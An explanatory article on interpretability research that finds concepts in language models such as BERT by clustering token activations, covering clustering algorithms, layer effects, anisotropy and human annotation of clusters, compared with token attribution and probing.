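# Finding concepts in language models by clustering token activations, compared with token attribution

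## Activations, concepts and two ways of explaining a language model

A language model is a neural network that processes text, for instance to fill in a missing word or to classify a film review as favourable or unfavourable. It contains millions or billions of numbers set during training, and a person can learn almost nothing from looking at them about why the model gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability research tries to describe the model's workings in units that people understand, such as input words or concepts. Token attribution gives every word of an input a score for its contribution to a prediction. To find concepts, researchers collect the vectors that a model computes for words in many different sentences, use an algorithm to group those that lie close together, and check whether the words in a group have something in common, such as being sums of money or names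 of football clubs.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, the Google model used in much of the work on clustering, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). Common words are single tokens, but rarer ones are split into several. For example, "disillusioned" becomes four tokens in BERT. Researchers who want one vector per word usually average the vectors of its pieces.

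The model looks up a vector for each token in a table and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector for every token by mixing in information from the other tokens, weighted by their relevance. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers; the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. A token's vector at a given layer is its activation (also called a "contextualised representation" or "hidden state"). Context on both sides of a token affects its activation in BERT, but only the preceding context does in decoder-only models such as the GPT series, which generate text from left to right.

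The word "trump", an example from *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024), shows the effect of context. It can be a verb ("no excuse can trump the evidence"), a surname ("Trump won Ohio") or part of the name of a building ("a flat in Trump Tower"). The word is spelled and capitalised the same way in the surname and the building name, so the lookup table supplies the same starting vector for both. The neighbouring words then separate their activations layer by layer.

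How far apart do they get? Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this for BERT, for GPT-2 and for ELMo, an earlier model built on recurrent networks. For a word $w$ that occurs in $n$ contexts, with activations $\mathbf{a}_1, \dots, \mathbf{a}_n$ at layer $\ell$, he took the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\text{SelfSim}_\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n^2 - n} \sum_{j} \sum_{k \neq j} \cos(\mathbf{a}_j, \mathbf{a}_k)$$

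A value of 1 means that context makes no difference. The raw value is misleading, however, because activations lie in a narrow cone. In GPT-2's last layer, even two random words have a cosine similarity close to 1. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average similarity of random words. The corrected value fell towards the upper layers in all three models, and was near its minimum in GPT-2's last layer. After a similar correction, the best single vector for a word explained, on average, less than 5% of the variation in that word's activations. The activations of words like "the" and "of" were among the most varied, although these words have few senses. This suggests that the variation depends more on the variety of contexts a word appears in than on its number of dictionary meanings.

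A word's activations can be spread out and still form groups. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, plotted the activations of "die" from Wikipedia sentences and got separate clusters for the German article, the verb and the gaming piece. Within one cluster, the points were also arranged by the number of people dying. The plotting method tends to preserve local clusters, so the plot alone would be weak evidence, but they also ran a test on the full vectors. They averaged the activations for each labelled word sense and assigned new occurrences to the nearest average. This gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 71.1, against 64.8 for always guessing the most frequent sense. So different senses do occupy different regions. But the averages came from labelled data, and if the activations within a region vary gradually,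 the researcher partly decides how finely to divide it.

To sort whole texts into categories, BERT puts a special classification token (CLS) in front of every input, and a small output layer turns that token's last-layer activation into a probability for each label. In a decoder-only model, the final token serves as the classification token because it alone has the whole input to its left. The classification token's activation is of little use for this until the model is trained further on the task, and Devlin and colleagues warn that BERT's is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before then. Even after this training, the classification token discards information about context that other tokens and intermediate layers hold, according to evidence cited in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

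### Which words mattered, and which kinds of thing

Researchers use token attribution to find out which input words drove a particular prediction, whereas they cluster activations to find out what kinds of thing the model distinguishes. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, likewise separates questions about a model's decisions from questions about its structure. This distinction largely coincides with the one between local and global explanations. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, define a local explanation as one that accounts for the prediction on one data point, and a global explanation as one that covers an entire model, a class or a set of examples. Attribution scores are local explanations, while an inventory of clusters is a global one and doesn't by itself show which clusters, if any, contributed to a particular prediction.

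A high attribution score on "trump" does not show whether the model treated the word as a verb or as a name, and Yu and colleagues argue that explanations made of salient words are therefore less informed than they could be. Reading the sentence does not settle the question, because the model may not give the word the sense a person would. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) reports such a case. In a sentence praising welfare staff for good "housekeeping" after they uncovered an error in benefits, BERT's activation for that word belonged to a cluster of female roles, along with "Mothers", "Granny" and "Nanny". A score on "housekeeping" would not have revealed the association. The association may still not affect any prediction, since Yu and colleagues propose only as a hypothesis that the cluster nearest to a word's activation is the facet the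 model uses.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Both kinds of explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the prediction. They imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

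In Jacovi and Goldberg's view, asking people whether an explanation looks right can therefore only measure plausibility. If people already understood how the model reached its prediction, they wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether people perform better with the explanation than without it doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon rely on the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

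They also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so any method will fail on some input, and it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Six years later, there is still no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can only assess it through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may produce different results.

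### When a cluster counts as a concept

Dalvi and colleagues define a concept, loosely by their own account, as "a group of words that are meaningful", meaning that people can state a linguistic relation between the words. Almost any kind of relation counts. Names of ice-hockey teams share a meaning, first-person singular verbs share a grammatical form, words beginning with "anti" share a string of letters, and the words in some groups share a position in the sentence.

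Under this definition, an algorithm cannot find concepts on its own. It produces clusters, and a cluster counts as a concept only once someone identifies what its members share. If nobody can, Dalvi and colleagues call the cluster uninterpretable, though they allow that BERT may have picked up a relation that people fail to grasp. An uninterpretable cluster could therefore be noise or a real distinction that people have no name for.

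Ghorbani and colleagues require the examples of a concept to be meaningful and to resemble one another. They also require the concept to be important, meaning that it must be present for the model to predict the class correctly. The definition by Dalvi and colleagues does not require importance. A cluster of monetary figures can meet that definition even if the model never uses the distinction for the task. A recognisable cluster therefore counts towards plausibility, but faithfulness has to be shown separately.

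### The contrast with probing

Before researchers began clustering activations, they usually studied what activations contain with probing classifiers. A researcher picks a property, such as part of speech, labels a set of words with it, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from each word's activation. If the classifier does well, the activations carry information about the property.

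A probe is limited to testing for categories that somebody chose beforehand. Standard part-of-speech labels, for example, put all cardinal numbers into one class. In BERT, Dalvi and colleagues found one cluster of decimals that stood for percentages and a neighbouring one of decimals that stood for sums of money. A researcher using the standard label would have had no reason to look for this difference.

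A probe's success can also come from the probe itself memorising its training data. Belinkov describes a control in which researchers train the probe on randomly assigned labels. Flexible probes often do well on both real and random labels. Clustering largely avoids this problem because no classifier has to learn the categories.

A third objection to probing, which also applies to clustering, is that a successful probe does not establish that the model uses the property. Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value for some property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it. Finding a cluster likewise shows how activations are arranged but does not establish what the model does with them.

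Probing still has a clear advantage over clustering because it works for any property with labelled data. *Asking without Telling* (Michael, Botha and Tenney, 2020) points out that clusters tend to follow whatever dominates the activations, often spelling or word sense. If no cluster matches a category, the model may still represent it less prominently.

### Where the method came from

By the early 1990s, before neural language models, researchers were already grouping words by the contexts they appear in. Static word vectors, which give each word one vector whatever the sentence, represent similarity as closeness in space. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that similar words lie close together and that the vector for "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" is nearest to "Queen". *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015)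 notes that names of countries, composers or universities tend to form their own clusters. But a static vector is the same for every sense of a word, so "trump" could belong to only one group.

The idea of using groups of activations to explain a model's predictions came from image recognition. Earlier concept-based methods required people to supply examples of each concept they wanted to test, so nobody could discover a concept they had not thought of. Ghorbani and colleagues automated the search. They cut 50 images of a class into segments at three levels of detail, ran each segment through the network, clustered the resulting activations, discarded outliers and scored each cluster for its importance to the class. For basketball, the players' jerseys scored as more important than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images they inspected contained a jersey. When they removed the five most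 important concepts from images the network had classified correctly, it misclassified more than 80% of them.

For text, Michael and colleagues found a way between probing and clustering. They trained a classifier on a yes-or-no question, for instance whether a phrase is a named entity, but made it answer by way of $N$ unnamed subclasses:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sigma\!\left(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\mathbf{W}_i \mathbf{x}}\right)$$

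Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a vector computed from the phrase's activations, $\mathbf{W}_i$ holds the weights of subclass $i$, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. A high score for any one subclass is enough for a "yes", so the classifier can sort entities into types that nobody has labelled. Two other terms in the training objective encourage it to use many subclasses and to assign each phrase clearly to one.

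The subclasses partly matched familiar categories. With ELMo, one matched persons well (F1 of 0.81, against 0.48 with BERT), while BERT gave a better match for dates (0.70 against 0.38). Laws, languages and events had almost no match with either model. With both models, the classifier also grouped small numbers, up to about seven, with ordinals like "third" and separately from larger numbers, a division that no annotation scheme contained. The classifier was given no information about categories such as persons or dates, so a match is good evidence that the activations separate them. Michael and colleagues add that the test has low power, so a missing category is only weak evidence that the activations don't separate it.

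In *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, Thompson and Mimno (2020) clustered token activations from Wikipedia articles, US Supreme Court opinions and Amazon reviews to find topics, which are sets of words that summarise what a collection of documents is about. They compared their clusters with topics from LDA, the standard statistical method. They measured coherence by how often a group's top words appear near one another in newspaper articles. BERT's clusters were about as coherent as LDA's topics at 50 and 100 groups, and more coherent at 500. The clusters also separated different uses of the same word. For example, "land" appeared in one cluster with "arrived" and "sailed" and in another with "acres" and "estate".

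Other models gave worse clusters. GPT-2's last layer clustered poorly, as expected when all activations point in nearly the same direction, but its earlier layers did better. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that beats it on many language tasks, clustered poorly at every layer the researchers tried, and they could not establish why. Evidently, a model can perform well without its activations falling into groups that this procedure recovers. Dalvi and colleagues then used clusters to study the model itself. They too worked without a supervising task, which they thought would influence the resulting concepts, and asked human annotators what, if anything, the members of each cluster had in common.

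## How token activations are grouped into clusters

To cluster activations, a researcher has to choose a text, a layer, a set of words, a distance measure and an algorithm. Each choice affects which concepts the researcher can find. Dalvi and colleagues made these choices for BERT, and several later papers copied their procedure with some important changes.

### From sentences to word vectors

Dalvi and colleagues randomly drew 250,000 sentences, about 5 million tokens, from a 359-million-token collection of news articles from 2018. A standard program split the sentences into words and punctuation marks. They then ran the sentences through the smaller version of BERT and recorded the activations at every layer. Where BERT had split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' activations to get one vector for each occurrence of the word. They clustered each layer's activations separately.

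Clustering can only find concepts that appear in the text used. A cluster of ice-hockey teams, for example, requires text that mentions several of them, as news does. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, studied models trained for particular tasks, such as judging sentiment, so they clustered activations from the training data for those tasks. Yu and colleagues did the same, but also treated each training sentence's classification token, which stands for the whole sentence, as another word. Their clusters can contain words, classification tokens or both.

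### What the filters leave out

Five million vectors were too many to cluster because the algorithm's memory use grows with the square of their number. Dalvi and colleagues therefore cut the sample to about 210,000 tokens, roughly 4% of the original. They dropped words that occur only once, closed-class (grammatical) words such as "the", "of" and "she", and tokens that occur more than 10 times.

The first filter keeps a name that the sample mentions only once from joining a cluster. The second rules out clusters of determiners, prepositions or pronouns, so their absence is not evidence about BERT. There is some reason to leave these words out, because their activations vary so much with context. The third filter removes the most text. Its limit of ten occurrences in 5 million tokens is two per million, which ordinary news words like "police" easily exceed. At least 21,000 different words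 remain, with 2 to 10 occurrences each. This selection favours names, figures and specialised terms, and leaves few chances to see one word split into several senses.

Later papers state different rules. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, also drew 250,000 sentences from the 2018 news collection, but they dropped words with fewer than 10 occurrences and kept at most 10 occurrences of each remaining word. This gave them 25,000 words with 10 contexts each. Taken literally, this rule and the earlier one give the same result only for words that occur exactly 10 times. Yu and colleagues drop words with fewer than 5 occurrences and keep up to 20 random occurrences of each of the rest, on the assumption that a word has at most 20 facets. They describe this as consistent with Dalvi and colleagues, whose published rule is different.

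The published rule may be loosely worded. Annotators labeled one of Dalvi and colleagues' clusters as months of the year, yet ordinary month names must occur more than 10 times in 250,000 news sentences. If 10 was a cap on the occurrences per word, common words stayed in the sample.

A cap on the number of occurrences per word keeps common words in the data without letting them dominate it, but a small sample can miss a rare sense. If 5% of a word's occurrences have a certain sense, the chance that a random sample of 20 includes it is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. For a sense with a 1% share, the chance is about 18%. Even if the sample includes the sense once, a single occurrence may not be enough to reveal it as separate.

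In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023) tested how filtering words by frequency affects the clusters. They clustered activations from layer 20 of Llama-2, a decoder-only model with 7 billion parameters, first with all words and then without those that occur fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times. The filter halved the data. The share of parts of speech that matched at least one cluster fell from 55.56% to 28.89%, while the share of clusters that matched a part of speech fell only from 27.50% to 22.17%. Hawasly and colleagues take this as evidence for using as much data as possible. However, determiners and prepositions are mostly very common words, so the filter may have removed some parts of speech almost entirely. Clustering a random half of the data would show how much of the drop comes from having less data rather than from losing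 those words.

### Ward's method and K-means

Two algorithms account for most of this work. Both use squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in two vectors:

$$\|\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}\|^2 = \sum_{i} (a_i - b_i)^2$$

Both also judge a cluster $C$ by how far its members lie from its centroid $\boldsymbol{\mu}_C$:

$$SS(C) = \sum_{\mathbf{a} \in C} \|\mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_C\|^2$$

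Dividing a cluster's sum of squares by its number of members gives the within-cluster variance. Ward's criterion uses the undivided sum, so large clusters count for more, even though it is known as the minimum-variance criterion.

Dalvi and colleagues used agglomerative hierarchical clustering with Ward's criterion. The algorithm starts with every vector in a cluster of its own. At each step it compares all pairs of clusters and merges the pair that adds least to the total sum of squares. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with $n_a$ and $n_b$ members, the added amount is

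$$\Delta(A, B) = \frac{n_a n_b}{n_a + n_b}\, \|\boldsymbol{\mu}_A - \boldsymbol{\mu}_B\|^2$$

The formula follows from the position of the new centroid, which lies on the line between the two old ones, at a fraction $n_b/(n_a+n_b)$ of the gap from $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$ and $n_a/(n_a+n_b)$ from $\boldsymbol{\mu}_B$. Measuring from the new centroid increases each old cluster's sum of squared distances by the cluster's size times the squared distance between its old centroid and the new one. The two increases sum to $\Delta$.

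The factor multiplying the distance is 1/2 for two single vectors, just under 1 for a single vector and a large cluster, and 50 for two clusters of 100. So among equally distant pairs, large clusters merge last. Dalvi and colleagues stopped at $K$ = 1,000 clusters, after about 209,000 mergers. The mergers form a tree that shows how the clusters relate to one another. For example, the cluster of decimals for percentages and the cluster of decimals for sums of money were siblings, meaning they would have merged with each other next. A researcher can get coarser concepts from the same tree without clustering again.

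K-means has no tree. The researcher sets $K$ at the outset, and the algorithm looks for the $K$ clusters that minimise

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{\mathbf{a} \in C_k} \|\mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_k\|^2$$

This is the same total that Ward's method tries to keep low, but the search is different. K-means starts from $K$ provisional centroids, often $K$ of the data points picked at random, and alternates between two steps:

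1. Assign every vector to its nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the average of the vectors now assigned to it.

Neither step can increase $J$, so the algorithm eventually converges. It may converge to a local minimum, a result that neither step can improve but that is not the best one.

### Five points by hand

Take the points 0, 1, 4, 5 and 10 on a line and ask for two clusters. In Ward's method, merging two single points costs half their squared distance. The cheapest mergers are 0 with 1 and 4 with 5, at 0.5 each. That leaves {0, 1} with centroid 0.5, {4, 5} with centroid 4.5, and {10}. The next merger has three possible costs:

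| Merger | Cost |
|---|---|
| {0, 1} with {4, 5} | (2 × 2 / 4) × 4² = 16 |
| {4, 5} with {10} | (2 × 1 / 3) × 5.5² ≈ 20.2 |
| {0, 1} with {10} | (2 × 1 / 3) × 9.5² ≈ 60.2 |

The first option adds the least to the total, so the method ends with {0, 1, 4, 5} and {10}. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 + 16 = 17, the lowest possible for two clusters.

If K-means starts with centroids at 1 and 5, it assigns points 0 and 1 to the first cluster and 4, 5 and 10 to the second. The centroids then move to 0.5 and about 6.33. Their midpoint is about 3.4, so no point changes cluster and the algorithm stops. The sum of squares is 0.5 for {0, 1} and about 20.7 for {4, 5, 10}, a total of about 21.2. K-means cannot reach the lower total of 17 from here, because 4 and 5 would both have to move to the first cluster, and each is nearer to its current centroid.

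But K-means reaches a total of 17 at once if it starts with centroids at 4 and 10. Of the ten pairs of points that could serve as starting centroids, six lead to a total of about 21.2 and three lead to 17. The result for the remaining pair, 0 and 10, depends on how the program breaks a tie. Because the starting centroids affect the result, researchers run K-means from several random seeds and keep the result with the lowest total. Hawasly and colleagues use 10 restarts. For the five points, the chance that 10 random starts all miss the best result is at most $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. With hundreds of clusters in 768 dimensions, there are too many possible starting points to list, so restarts improve the odds by an unknown amount.

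Ward's method does not need seeds, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best result either, because it never undoes a merger. To group the points 0, 3, 5 and 8 into two clusters, it joins 3 and 5 first and ends with a total squared distance from the cluster means of about 12.7. The clusters {0, 3} and {5, 8} would have given 9.

The point at 10 also shows that an outlier can end up in a cluster of its own under Ward's method. When Hawasly and colleagues ran both algorithms on the same activations, Ward's method produced more small clusters and a longer tail of very large ones. Its median cluster size was 275 words, compared with 319 for K-means. They suggest that sensitivity to outliers may explain the tail.

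K-means and Ward's method also allow clusters of different shapes. K-means assigns every vector to the nearest centroid, so the border between two clusters is always flat and halfway between their centroids. Ward's method doesn't restrict borders this way. Dalvi and colleagues found that assigning new words to their clusters by nearest centroid was inaccurate because the clusters were irregular and far from spherical, so they trained a classifier instead. If the concepts in a model have such shapes, K-means may split some of them between clusters.

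### What the choice of layer changes

Dalvi and colleagues compared BERT's layers by counting how many clusters matched existing categories. Among the vectors from the lookup table, clusters of words that share a string of letters dominate. Averaging over pieces helps explain this, since two words that share a piece also share part of their average. Clusters based on shared letters become rarer with every layer. Clusters based on suffixes peak in the lower-middle layers, and clusters based on parts of speech peak in the middle and upper layers. Matches with WordNet, a database that groups words by dictionary meaning, are most frequent near the input and decline after the middle layers.

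Sajjad and colleagues found much the same in seven models, with grammatical categories best represented around layers 8 to 10. They say WordNet matches decline because WordNet's categories, like the lookup table, ignore context, whereas a word's part of speech depends on the sentence. The exception was ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer and whose layers differed much less. For most models, then, a claim that the model has a certain concept is incomplete without specifying the layer.

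Training a model for a task changes the upper layers most. Durrani and colleagues clustered BERT's activations before and after training it to judge sentiment. The clusters in the lower layers largely survived, but those in the top layers no longer overlapped with the original ones. In the upper layers of the trained model, they found clusters whose words came almost entirely from positive sentences or almost entirely from negative ones. The original model had no such clusters in any layer. The share of clusters matching a part of speech fell below 5% in the final layers. When they trained BERT to label parts of speech instead, that share rose above 80%. Clusters in the last layer are therefore useful for finding distinctions that matter to the task, but they are a poor guide to what the model knows about language in general.

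In one example, Yu and colleagues took a negative review and looked up the cluster of its highest-scoring token at three depths of a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews. At the lookup table, the cluster contained comparative and superlative adjectives, both favourable and unfavourable. At layer 6 it contained negative adjectives and adverbs, and at layer 12 it consisted of classification tokens from similar sentences.

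### Distance and the narrow cone

The upper layers also make distances harder to interpret. Isotropic vectors point equally in all directions, so two random words have an average cosine similarity of 0. Anisotropy is the departure from this. Ethayarajh found that the average in GPT-2 stays at roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rises steeply. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports 0.997 for GPT-2, compared with 0.192 for GloVe's static vectors. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) reports that GPT-2 and XLNet are far more anisotropic than BERT.

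The usual picture is of vectors crowded into a narrow cone. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) traces the cone to training, which pulls the vector of the correct word towards the current activation and pushes all the others away, so that the word vectors pile up in one region. But the cone may owe much to a few numbers in each vector. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split cosine similarity into the contributions of the individual dimensions:

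$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

In two of XLNet's upper layers, a single dimension accounted for about 99% of the average similarity between random words. In the final layer, one dimension had a mean of 180, while the mean over all the others was close to 0.

The simplest remedy is centring, which means subtracting the average of all vectors from each one. This can change cosine similarity drastically. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but subtracting their average, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Their squared Euclidean distance is 4 both before and after, because subtracting the same vector from every point doesn't change the distances between them. Centring alone therefore has no effect on Ward's method or on K-means as defined above, and a cone that results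 only from a large common offset doesn't harm either method.

*Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) indicates how large this offset is. It divides the average squared length of the activations into three parts, due to their common mean, differences between words, and differences between occurrences of the same word. In six models, the common mean's share generally grew with depth. Centring removes only this part. Differences between occurrences of the same word make up a growing share of the remaining variation in deeper layers, so clusters there should be less likely to follow spelling.

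Unequal variance is a more serious problem for Euclidean clustering, because a dimension with a large variance has a large weight in every squared distance. The "rogue dimensions" that Timkey and van Schijndel identified lie far from zero and also vary much more than the rest. When they removed one dimension from BERT's layer 11 and recomputed the similarities between random word pairs, the new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. They report similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

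Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the model depends on these dimensions as heavily as the distance does by setting individual dimensions to zero and measuring how much the model's word predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated similarity did not have a similarly dominant effect on the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. These dimensions were correlated with a word's position in the text and with punctuation. This might explain why Dalvi and colleagues found clusters of sentence-initial words mainly in BERT's last layers, which they called somewhat unexpected, but neither paper tests the connection.

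Normalising can mean several operations, and they affect clustering differently:

- Scaling each vector to length 1 makes squared Euclidean distance equal to $2 - 2\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v})$, so clustering then follows cosine similarity. Centring beforehand does make a difference in this case.
- Standardising subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so no dimension outweighs the others. After this step, Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosine similarity agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, and that the later layers no longer looked worse than the earlier ones.
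- Whitening also removes the correlations between dimensions. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, it brought the average cosine of all seven models down to between 0.001 and 0.040.

A lower average cosine similarity doesn't guarantee better clusters. In speech models, *Discrete Speech Unit Extraction via Independent Component Analysis* (2025) found that cosine similarities between K-means centroids were around 0.6 on raw activations, and that the centroids were nearly at right angles after preprocessing. This confirms that the geometry changed, but the clusters may be no more meaningful than before. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites Ait-Saada and Nadif, who found that greater isotropy does not necessarily improve clustering, and Mickus and colleagues, who argued that there is a trade-off between isotropy and well-separated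 clusters. A trade-off makes sense because well-separated clusters produce a large variance along the directions that separate them, and whitening shrinks that variance. *A Cluster-based Approach* compromises by running K-means first and then removing the dominant directions within each cluster.

Whether activations form a cone is disputed. *IsoScore* (2021) argues that average cosine similarity does not measure isotropy, and that strongly anisotropic activations need not form a cone. Later layers are not significantly less isotropic than earlier ones by the paper's own measure.

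Sajjad and colleagues did not reduce the number of dimensions before clustering because they feared losing information and wanted to stay true to the original space. Dalvi and colleagues also describe no rescaling, but suggest that accounting for the main directions of variation might allow a more controlled analysis. If the activations are left as they are, Euclidean distance weights each dimension by its variance, whether or not the model's predictions depend on it to the same degree.

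## Naming the clusters and checking that they mean something

Ward's method and K-means return $K$ clusters from any set of vectors, even random ones, so finding a cluster is no evidence that its members have anything in common. The most direct check is to show the clusters to people.

### What annotators found in BERT's last layer

Dalvi and colleagues randomly picked 279 of the 1,000 clusters in BERT's last layer and gave them to three annotators. They left out the other layers because annotation is expensive. The annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, with frequent words in larger type, and could read the sentences the words came from. They judged whether each cluster was meaningful, answering "yes", "no" or "don't know or can't judge". If they answered "yes", they had to name the cluster, using either an existing label or a new one.

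The labels run from general to specific, as in "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", and one cluster can have several. For instance, a cluster of German footballers' first names that all appear at the start of a sentence would get separate labels for national origin, sport, first names and sentence position.

After disagreements were resolved, 243 clusters (87.1%) counted as meaningful and 36 did not. Because the sample was random, the share for the whole layer is probably within four percentage points of this. The main text reports 174 different labels, although the appendix gives 183. Of the 174 labels, 152 concern meaning, 11 spelling, 10 word class or form, and one sentence position. But annotators were instructed to consider meaning before syntax, so these counts are weak evidence that BERT organises words mainly by meaning.

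Many clusters were finer than standard categories. Decimals in percentages and decimals in sums of money formed separate clusters, and other clusters contained places in Germany, references to the 18th and 19th centuries, and names from *Game of Thrones*. Land, sea and air animals also fell into separate groups.

Some clusters reveal stereotypes. One cluster of female roles contained "housekeeping", "housekeeper" and "Maid" alongside "Moms" and "Aunt". In a list of booked footballers, the name "Musa" belonged to a cluster of names from the Arab region, although nothing in the sentence mentioned the player's background. Dalvi and colleagues warn that a model for loan applications should not rely on such associations.

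### How far the annotators agreed

Dalvi and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. On whether a cluster is meaningful, raw agreement was 91.7%. Chance alone would give about 79%, because most answers were "yes". The resulting kappa was 0.61, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement.

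However, these figures compare each annotator with the final answer, which that annotator helped decide, rather than with the other annotators. If the final answer was always the majority's and every answer is treated as a yes or a no, the reported figures imply that about a quarter of the clusters had one dissenting annotator and that two annotators agreed about 83% of the time. Kappa between annotators would then be only about 0.2. The 87.1% is therefore best read as a panel's verdict, and a single person could well accept a different set of clusters.

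*ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the annotation software and mentions six linguists rather than three annotators. The software offers a Google search for unfamiliar words, which should help with obscure names. It also displays automatic labels based on existing linguistic categories. If the annotators saw those labels before answering, some of their agreement may come from having seen the same suggestions.

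Dalvi and colleagues also tested whether the labelled clusters extend to words outside the original sample. Their classifier for assigning new words to clusters reached a precision of 75% on held-out data. They then used it to label about a million words in 2 million new sentences, accepting only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.97. So the clusters are not just accidents of one sample, though a classifier can also learn to recognise a cluster that has no meaning to humans.

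### Alignment and coverage

Annotation is too slow for comparing every layer of several models, so researchers also use categories that linguists have already defined. A program tags every word, for instance with its part of speech, and the researchers count the clusters in which almost all the words have the same tag.

Hawasly and colleagues turned this into two scores. Let $C_e$ be one of $m$ clusters, $C_h$ the set of words in one of $n$ human categories, and $\theta$ a threshold. A cluster matches a category if

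$$\frac{|C_e \cap C_h|}{|C_e|} \geq \theta$$

Alignment and coverage are then

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{clusters that match some category}}{m}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{categories that some cluster matches}}{n}$$

The overall score is the average of the two. Hawasly and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.95, while Dalvi and colleagues used 0.9.

As an invented example, take 100 words in three categories and five clusters of 20 words each:

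| Cluster | Numbers | Past-tense verbs | Adjectives | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 19 | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| C | 0 | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| D | 1 | 11 | 8 | 55% |
| E | 0 | 8 | 12 | 60% |

At a threshold of 0.9, clusters A, B and C each match a category, so alignment is 3/5, or 60%. They match numbers and past-tense verbs but not adjectives, so coverage is 2/3, or 67%, and the overall score is 0.63. At 0.95, cluster C no longer matches, so alignment falls to 40%, coverage to 33% and the overall score to 0.37. When there are few categories, one borderline cluster can change the result a lot.

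Coverage can also count a category as covered when a cluster contains only part of it. At the lower threshold, past-tense verbs count as covered, although cluster C contains only 18 of the 38. The formula divides by the size of the cluster, so a cluster of 20 verbs and nothing else would cover a category of 10,000 verbs. Very small clusters also inflate alignment, since a cluster with one word always matches. Hawasly and colleagues therefore count only clusters with more than five different words.

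Sajjad and colleagues' published formula divides by the size of the human category instead. With that formula, no cluster in the example would match any category, because none contains 90% of one. A single cluster among 1,000 is also very unlikely to contain 90% of all nouns, so the many matches they report suggest that they actually divided by cluster size.

A high threshold gives some protection against chance alignments. If 40% of all words are nouns, the probability that ten random words include at least nine nouns is below 0.2%. But if 90% of words share a tag, the probability rises to about 74%. An alignment score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the most frequent categories are.

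### How far BERT's clusters match known categories

For BERT's last layer, at a threshold of 0.9, Dalvi and colleagues report these matches:

| Kind of category | Matching clusters, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 297 |
| Letter casing | 229 |
| Semantic tags | 96 |
| CCG tags (how a word combines with its neighbours) | 87 |
| Chunks (position in a phrase) | 63 |
| WordNet | 39 |
| First word of a sentence | 35 |
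| Shared strings of letters | 20 |
| LIWC (a psychological word list) | 15 |
| Suffixes | 5 |

Each kind of category matches less than a third of the clusters, but annotators found 87.1% of a random sample meaningful. So clusters that match no category are often still meaningful to people. Some may go unmatched because the tags are too fine. For example, one unmatched cluster contained verbs in several forms, each of which has its own tag. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad classes, the share of matching clusters rose from 30% to 50%. Another unmatched cluster consisted of compound words, for which they had no category, and others were uninterpretable.

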